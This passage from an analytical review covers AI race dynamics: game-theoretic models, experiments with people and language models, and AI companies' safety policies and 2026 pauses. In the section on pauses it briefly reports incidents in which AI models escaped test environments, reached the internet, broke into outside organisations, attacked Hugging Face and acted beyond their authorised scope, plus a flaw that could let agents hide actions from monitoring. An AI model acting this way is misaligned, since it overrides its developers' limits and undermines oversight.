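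Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. An independent evaluator working inside each company could shorten or remove the lag. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news can weaken restraint, but the two models differ in what companies know about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company knows that its rival wants to avoid a catastrophe and worries only about a secret head start. A company in *Racing to Ruin* may doubt that its rival would ever stop, and monitoring lets it wait for proof.

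Cooperation between companies isn't always safe, either. In the example with stronger rivalry, both companies could earn more by taking turns developing beyond what safety research can handle than by pacing. Each would accept the danger during its rival's turn in return for a turn of its own.

### Whether states are in a prisoner's dilemma

Analysts disagree about which game the United States and China are playing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues the opposite using a very simple model.

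If neither state builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one builds it and keeps control, the builder gains W and the other state loses W. If both try, each has an even chance of being first. Whoever is first loses control with probability q, and both states then lose D. A state that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD. It does better not to build if this is below zero, which happens when

q > W / (W + D)

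The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this level of risk and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay considers 9 a conservative ratio and concludes that, by the company heads' own estimates, a treaty with China should be possible in principle. This follows from the estimates of Amodei and Musk, who put the risk at 10 percent or more, but not from the statements of Altman and Hassabis, who have said only that it is not zero.

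Just above the crossover, a treaty would also be extremely fragile, because each state would need to be almost certain that the other would comply. In this model, the probability of compliance has to exceed (1 − q)W / (qD). When D is 9 times W, the results are:

| Probability of losing control | Confidence needed in the other state |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

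The essay replies to a post by Hunter Ash, who argued that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and retaliate if attacked. But if building an AI that may be uncontrollable is as dangerous as using it, a country that keeps its promise not to build one has nothing to retaliate with when a rival secretly builds one and keeps control of it. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the probability of catastrophe was well above 50 percent.

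That figure is right only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. But Ash's worry about losing matters more than the essay's classification suggests. The harm from losing doesn't affect where the crossover lies, because a state that builds alone doesn't lose, but it does affect how much confidence the state needs. At a 20 percent risk, if losing to a rival is three times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence rises from 44 to 62 percent.

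The value of D compared with W is also open to dispute. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save them from ageing may value winning almost as much as they fear a catastrophe. Such a leader would be in a prisoner's dilemma unless the risk was close to 50 percent.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one state may have a lead, and ask when each state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. In the model, racing makes a state faster but gives it a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a risk it does not have if it pauses. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and in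 the harshest version of the model, losing without one is worth 0.

The outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe is, measured in multiples of a safe win. The following figures come from their formulas, with little technological uncertainty. In the right-hand column, the leading state would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice:

| Outcome | Two equal states | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|
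| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

When two states are equal, the outcome depends on trust across a wide middle range. A clear lead removes this range, because the leader can pause whatever its rival does. The laggard then pauses too if the catastrophe is bad enough.

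If it is not, the laggard tries to overtake. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", citing the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence. In the model, pausing alone does reduce a leading state's chance of winning, from 88 to 62 percent. But this is an objection to pausing alone. One company's investment plan is weak evidence of whether the Chinese government would keep a treaty that bound both countries.

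Pausing becomes more attractive when less depends on winning or when luck matters more. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 rather than 0, equal states both pause once a catastrophe is more than 5.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If technological uncertainty doubles instead, the threshold falls to 2.2, because racing then gives a state less of an advantage over a rival that pauses.

Roussel and colleagues' model makes restraint look easier than the essay's does. At a 15 percent risk, the essay's game becomes a stag hunt only if a catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the threshold is 1.6. The thresholds differ because of what happens after both states pause. In the essay, nobody builds superintelligence and both states get nothing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause makes the technology completely safe and one of the two states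 still wins, so each expects half the value of a safe win. If a joint pause were worth nothing, their threshold would also be 5.7. Their case for a moratorium therefore depends on both the fear of a catastrophe and the hope that states can use the time to make superintelligence safe.

They also argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite the 2023 open letter in which over 30,000 signatories called for a six-month pause, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries made at Bletchley Park that year, and the founding of government AI safety institutes. These events show growing concern, but they don't show how officials weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. More recent evidence suggests the opposite, at least in Washington. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

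### Verification, the value of a lead and control

People who expect a rival state to press ahead usually doubt that anyone could verify an agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "breakout" would be too easy, because a country could break the agreement with a sudden burst of AI-driven progress and reach superintelligence before others could respond. This is the problem of hidden progress, but the country would gain much more from it, so even a short delay in detection might be too long.

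Supporters of an agreement accept much of this. Rendall and colleagues write that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of verification could prevent a moratorium even if both states wanted one. They disagree with Aschenbrenner partly about what inspectors would have to find. Judging how capable a secret model is would be very difficult. Checking whether the largest data centres are running is easier, but works only if superintelligence needs data centres that large.

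The two sides also disagree about what a lead is worth. Aschenbrenner thinks a state that falls months behind could stay behind permanently. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. They also cite others who expect spies to erase any lead. If Fearon or the others are right, a state loses less by keeping an agreement that its rival breaks, so it needs to trust its rival less before signing one.

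Even if a lead would be very valuable, racing might not be the better choice. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. According to Roussel and colleagues' summary, Katzke and Futerman see the race as a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because racing makes war between great powers and loss of control over AI more likely. The more decisive a lead would be, the more reason the lagging state has to stop the leader by sabotage or force.

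It is uncertain how likely such an attack is. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would lightly attack another nuclear power over data centres, especially while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat of war is therefore a weak deterrent early in a race, but war becomes a serious danger near the end.

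Those who favour racing tend to assume that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. If the builder is likely to lose control, there is much less to gain from finishing first. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view, although the competitors all say they are racing. Their racing is evidence that they believe winning would benefit them, but they could be mistaken.

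Both states would have to take the risk seriously for an agreement to hold. Suppose they agree that a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the probability of losing control at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent. The worried state would pause if it trusted its rival. The confident state expects to gain by building even if the other pauses, so it will race, and the worried state, knowing this, will race too. Inspections alone can't solve this, because the worried state already correctly expects its rival to race. The two would have to agree more closely on the danger, or the agreement would need penalties large enough to deter the confident state.

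## How people and AI models behave in experimental races

In the models, developers compare payoffs and take the better option, but real people may not. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han therefore paid people to race each other in pairs, and reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Han also co-wrote the 2020 model the game is based on, and the Future of Life Institute helped fund his work.

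### The game

Each player played a company competing with another for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and risk. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

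In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it.

Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback, in which the winner would lose everything it had earned in the race, including the prize. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 percent risk. The loser got no prize but faced no risk of a setback.

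The payoffs for players who make the same choice throughout a race of nine rounds, the expected length, are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two players do slightly better if both are Unsafe. At 60 and 90 percent, the payoffs in the table form a stag hunt, so Safe is the better choice only against a Safe rival. But players could change their choice every round, and a single Unsafe move beats a rival who always plays Safe. At a maximum of 60 percent, that move carries a risk of less than 7 percent and raises expected earnings from 59 points to 103.

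### Two failed predictions

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions publicly. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk to predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at the 60 percent maximum and 56.4 percent at the 90 percent maximum. This is surprising because two players who always choose Unsafe earn four times as much at 60 percent as at 90. Before the race, the researchers measured each player's attitude to risk by having them pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not predict play in the race.

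The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing these results. Its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a small but statistically significant difference. However, the researchers ran this version months later with a different mix of people. About 69 percent of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that account for nationality and for the link between two players in the same race, so there is only weak evidence that the size of the risk mattered.

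### Reacting to a rival

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round on. Their fullest regression gives these results:

| What happened earlier | Coefficient | Odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 83% higher |
| The player is one step further ahead | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | 26% lower |
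| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (p below 0.1) | 24% higher |

A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 65 percent chance after the rival chose Unsafe. The coefficient for the rival's move applies when the player's own last move was Safe, and the coefficient for being ahead applies when both players' last moves were Safe.

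The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is the least robust of the three. If the regression leaves out the first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is not significant. When the player's own last move was Unsafe and the rival's was Safe, the coefficients add up to +0.17, so being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler regression with one position effect for all situations shows no clear effect in either direction.

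The evidence that players respond to a rival's Unsafe move is stronger, but the size of the response depends on the method. In the preregistered regression, the coefficient is only 0.282 and just misses significance (p = 0.057). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were also much less likely to choose it again in that regression, a pattern that does not appear in the fuller one. The results may differ because the preregistered regression allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout. Without that allowance, two players who would both have chosen Unsafe anyway can appear to be reacting to each other.

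All three findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers searched for them after seeing the data. Anyone who tests many possible patterns will find some by chance, and a p-value of 0.048 does little to rule that out. The researchers also did not control who fell behind or whose rival played Unsafe, because both resulted from the players' own earlier choices. A new experiment could settle the question by giving randomly chosen players a head start, or by pairing people with a computer that plays Unsafe at random.

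Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy strategies that earn more. When players reliably copy the better strategy, the simulation predicts almost constant Unsafe play at 10 and 60 percent and almost none at 90 percent. Real players' behavior changed much less. The simulation fits their behavior best when copying is so unreliable that a player switches to a strategy earning 50 points more only about 62 percent of the time. The simulation shows that copying a rival's last move can be advantageous, but it is weak evidence that people copied for that reason.

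### What the experiment leaves out

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition makes people take more risk. That would require a comparison group who chose between Safe and Unsafe development without a rival. The researchers acknowledge that they varied only the maximum risk and kept the competition the same.

The danger was also limited to the winner, whom a setback ruined. The loser kept their earnings, so a player could avoid the danger by losing. When the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, this makes it worthwhile to start Safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who is always Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind, loses, and never faces the setback. Falling behind in a real race would not protect a company from a catastrophe. The experiment also had no bystanders who could be harmed.

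The players were anonymous volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their average age was 28.5, and they received £2 for about 20 minutes plus a bonus of up to £5. They could not talk, make agreements or consult anyone. The results still have some value despite the small stakes, since people who respond to a rival over £2 might also do so over more. But someone may take risks with £2 and be very careful with a company, or the reverse.

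### Older contests

Economists studied risk-taking in contests long before the AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han review that work and report that people often take more risk when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes most of the reward. The results also vary with the contest's rules and with whether people won or lost before.

In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) had pairs of people choose between a safe and a risky strategy, sometimes with one of them already ahead. In their theory, the best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. Most participants behaved roughly as the theory predicted.

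Suppose the leader in a race is ahead by 1 point, and a gamble either adds or subtracts 2 points with equal probability. If the laggard gambles and the leader plays safe, the laggard wins half the time. If both gamble and the outcomes are independent, the laggard wins only a quarter of the time. If both gambles always turn out the same way, the laggard never wins, because the leader keeps its 1-point lead. A leader can therefore have good reason to copy a rival's risky choice, especially if both are betting on the same method. With a lead of 3 points, the leader can play safe, because one gamble can't close the gap.

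Leaders may also take risks to save money. *Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition* (Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck, 2008) describes a game in which players choose how much to invest in winning once they know the level of risk. The stronger player usually wants low risk, because luck could wipe out its advantage. But high risk can lead both sides to invest less, which saves the stronger player money. In the laboratory, players clearly responded to how risk changed their chance of winning, and the saving seemed to influence them too.

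These effects are hard to study outside a laboratory because falling behind can change how hard competitors try as well as how much risk they take. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, point out that an early win can make the leader try harder, because the leader then has more to gain from the next stage. A trailing competitor that loses heavily may therefore have taken a gamble that failed, or may have faced a leader who was trying harder.

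These contests give better evidence than the AI race experiment that relative position affects risk-taking, because in some of them researchers set the lead deliberately. But in most of them, a player whose gamble fails loses points or a prize, and no one else is harmed. The contests help explain why a struggling company might rush a product, but they can't show how its managers would treat a risk to everyone's lives, including their own.

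### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors. They compared seven models, most of them small and cheap versions, with each model playing against a copy of itself. The share of Unsafe choices differed far more between models than between the risk levels people faced:

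| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People (after the first round) | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The two strongest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, averaged 22 and 33 percent over the first five rounds, compared with 56 percent for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk. This pattern also earns the most for two players who always make the same choice.

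People's play varied much more than that of any single language model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each race into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two, both of which began with each side playing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but about half of its games fitted none of the eleven patterns, so a similar average is poor evidence that a model plays like a person.

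The models also reacted to different things. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice from both players' last moves, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round number. The rival's last move was the most useful predictor for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap was most useful for GPT-5-nano and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models. Even with all five inputs, the program scored only 54 percent when predicting people's choices, on a measure where guessing scores 50, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

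Adding players had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. In several of the theoretical models, each extra rival makes a race more dangerous. These results are a weak test of that prediction, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

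A small change in the instructions could also greatly change how the models played. The researchers told some models that their company's executive had a particular attitude to risk, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very bold. Moving from very cautious to very bold raised these models' Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference to their play.

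It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its play under different cover stories depended on which letter meant Safe. The other models may understand the game better, but the paper contains no equivalent test of them.

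The language-model results are weak evidence of how companies decide. A company's choices come from executives, investors and employees who disagree with one another and bear the consequences. The language models had nothing at stake, and one sentence about an imaginary executive could reverse their behaviour. Pham and colleagues do not claim that the models can stand in for human players, and they describe their findings as exploratory.

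### Role-playing exercises

Role-playing exercises include much of what the experiments leave out, such as negotiation, secrecy and disagreement between companies and governments. In "Intelligence Rising", teams usually play two governments, such as China and the United States, and two companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shorter version. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, and his colleagues built an online version but find the in-person games more instructive.

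Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, looked for recurring patterns in 43 games played over four years. Their evidence is the experience of the people who ran the games, who can notice moves that a payoff table leaves out, such as a government taking over a company or a team breaking a treaty it has just signed. But these people may also remember dramatic games better than dull ones, and they helped shape the games they describe.

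The exercises can't show how likely an outcome is, because the designers decide how dangerous AI is and how quickly it improves. How a role is written matters just as much. If the instructions for the American president describe someone who fears a catastrophe and can make other countries cooperate, a pause is more likely than if they describe someone who wants to win. Players also know that the outcome won't harm them, which could make them bolder than real leaders or more willing to sign agreements.

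Organisers of a role-playing exercise could test a specific claim by changing one rule in some games, chosen at random. For example, they could let teams inspect each other's data centres in half of the games and compare how often agreements lasted with and without inspections. Forty full-length games would take at least 160 hours, which helps explain why researchers who want large samples use short games in which players choose between two buttons.

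## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

AI companies' rules, pauses and delays provide evidence that laboratory experiments cannot, because volunteers in an experiment risk only a few pounds, while the companies risk their market position and, if their own warnings are right, everyone's lives. A company may change its precautions because of its rivals, because an incident alarmed it, or because a law requires it. Its own explanation helps to identify the reason, but companies have an interest in claiming that they were forced into decisions that suited them and that they acted on principle when a decision hurt their business.

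### Safety rules that refer to rivals

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. When it updated the framework in April 2025, OpenAI said that if a competitor "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

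Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. How worrying the clause is depends on the kind of harm. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's system, a second system that gives the same help adds little danger. But every system that might escape its developer's control is a new source of danger. A rival's carelessness is therefore a much weaker reason to relax precautions against losing control than to relax precautions against misuse.

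Anthropic went further in February 2026. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the research organisation GovAI explains in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before it had adequate safeguards. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the commitments to delay do:

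| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors at the frontier can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has one better precaution that is cheap to copy | Try to match it, but not necessarily delay |

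These commitments cover models that could roughly compress two years of AI progress into one. None of them requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation in the race models. Amodei has since written that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead. Strong evidence about every competitor is also hard to get. If Anthropic had five competitors and were 80 percent sure about each one independently, it would be only 33 percent sure about all five.

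Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not happened yet and said it changed the rule in anticipation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

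Competition is the best explanation for this change, partly because it is an unflattering reason for a company to give. Anthropic also found its old lists of required safeguards too rigid, but it could have dropped the lists, left the details open, and still kept an unconditional promise to delay. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its word.

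Companies can easily change voluntary rules more than once. Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times by 8 July, according to the changelog in a later edition (2026). The number of revisions does not show whether the rules became weaker or stronger.

### Time for testing

A company can also save time by testing less, without changing any written rule. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI's updated framework combines automated tests with more detailed reviews. Automation and experience with similar models could shorten reviews without making them worse. It would be more worrying if testers were still finding serious problems in the last days before a release.

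In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. The company said the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That is plausible, but the change would also have helped a company trying to move quickly.

Outside reviewers have found problems that OpenAI's own checks missed. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research discovered several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review does not show that haste caused the weaknesses.

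### Pauses and delays in 2026

Several companies also slowed down in 2026, although no common rule required it:

| Decision | Length | Stated reason or preceding event |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused part of its training in August | Two weeks | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments in the summer | Several weeks | Its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests |
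| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September | 11 days | A model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date found | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Meta delayed a Muse model | No length found | Safety and security concerns |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model in November | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no incident |

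Incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's two training pauses. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. Axios reported that training aimed at deployment was paused for two weeks, while OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

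OpenAI's September pause in training began after another model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape, which the company fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Competition may still have shortened the pause, but outsiders can't know how long OpenAI would have waited without rivals.

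OpenAI explained the repairs and the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. A rival that had paused in response and relied on public announcements would have lost three weeks of training. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, this kind of delay in noticing a rival's move can weaken restraint.

The shelved release is harder to interpret because a company that cared only about sales might have made the same decision. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is a safety problem, but customers would not want such a product either.

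Anthropic's November delay is the only one in the table that the company says was not prompted by an incident. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability research to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 other employees (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*). Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

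The companies have published little about how far these decisions set them back. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the September pause had done real competitive harm but gave no figure. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and said the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Six weeks would be about half of a company's lead over a rival three months behind.

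Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier delay. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in the same month the delay began, so weakening its written rule did not stop it from holding back a model. But holding back a finished model postpones income while allowing capability research to continue, whereas pausing training slows the research too.

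### Whether rivals slowed too

There is little sign that one company's pause made others slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training, though it almost certainly did not know about the pause when it planned the release. It also released two updated models on 9 November, during its own training delay.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary and a weak source. These dates are weak evidence about training, because a company can release models it finished earlier or slow its research without announcing it. The pauses were short and became public late, so they were a poor test of whether rivals would follow a longer, visible pause.

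### What the leaders asked for

In January, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same. By July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask their employers to slow down alone.

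On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what more capable agents might do. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. Bostrom's case for a late pause relies on the same idea.

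Amodei's plan had three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, the news agency ANI reported. The firm commitments were therefore to inspection, while the slowdown still depended on an agreement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need a common slowdown and pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model, according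 to ETV Bharat. His example shows that a company can delay a product by itself, but not that it would do so when it had much more to gain by going ahead.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Compliance is voluntary, the Associated Press reported. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the incentive to race unchanged. Its audits could still make a later speed limit easier to check.

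The leaders made larger requests on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements, including audits and a limit on how quickly a new model can help build the next one. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis supported the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article. The article also noted that there had been no new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. New legal duties therefore can't explain the autumn pauses, though fear of future ones might.

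### Whether companies kept the pledge on inspection

Anthropic carried out part of its September pledge within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR now had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. The team's six members have company computers and office space. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

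Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the biological and chemical part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

The critic thezvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. If that is right, competition makes companies hide information their rivals would need to trust an agreement to slow down. But an evaluator may not need all of that information. To confirm that a training run has not started, METR would need access to computing records but not to the model's design.

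### Those who reject slowing, and those who want more

Trump opposes anything that might hold the industry back. On the day he signed the Accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) had already listed his resistance as an obstacle to slowing, along with profit and competition at home and abroad. His administration does not want the United States to lose its lead over China, so it sees a slowdown as a disadvantage unless China slows too.

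Chinese critics distrust the proposal for the opposite reason. China has called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei's plan invites this reading because it calls for both talks with China and continued limits on chip exports. In September, the two governments took a small step towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help prevent misunderstandings, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

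David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large companies can afford audits and risk assessments that small ones can't. This is a fair objection to fixed paperwork costs. It applies less to a waiting period for the most advanced models, which would mostly delay the companies at the frontier. Exempting smaller developers would reduce the problem, but AI safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and modify.

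Others think Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. If China refused, he would have development resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

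### What such cases can show about motive

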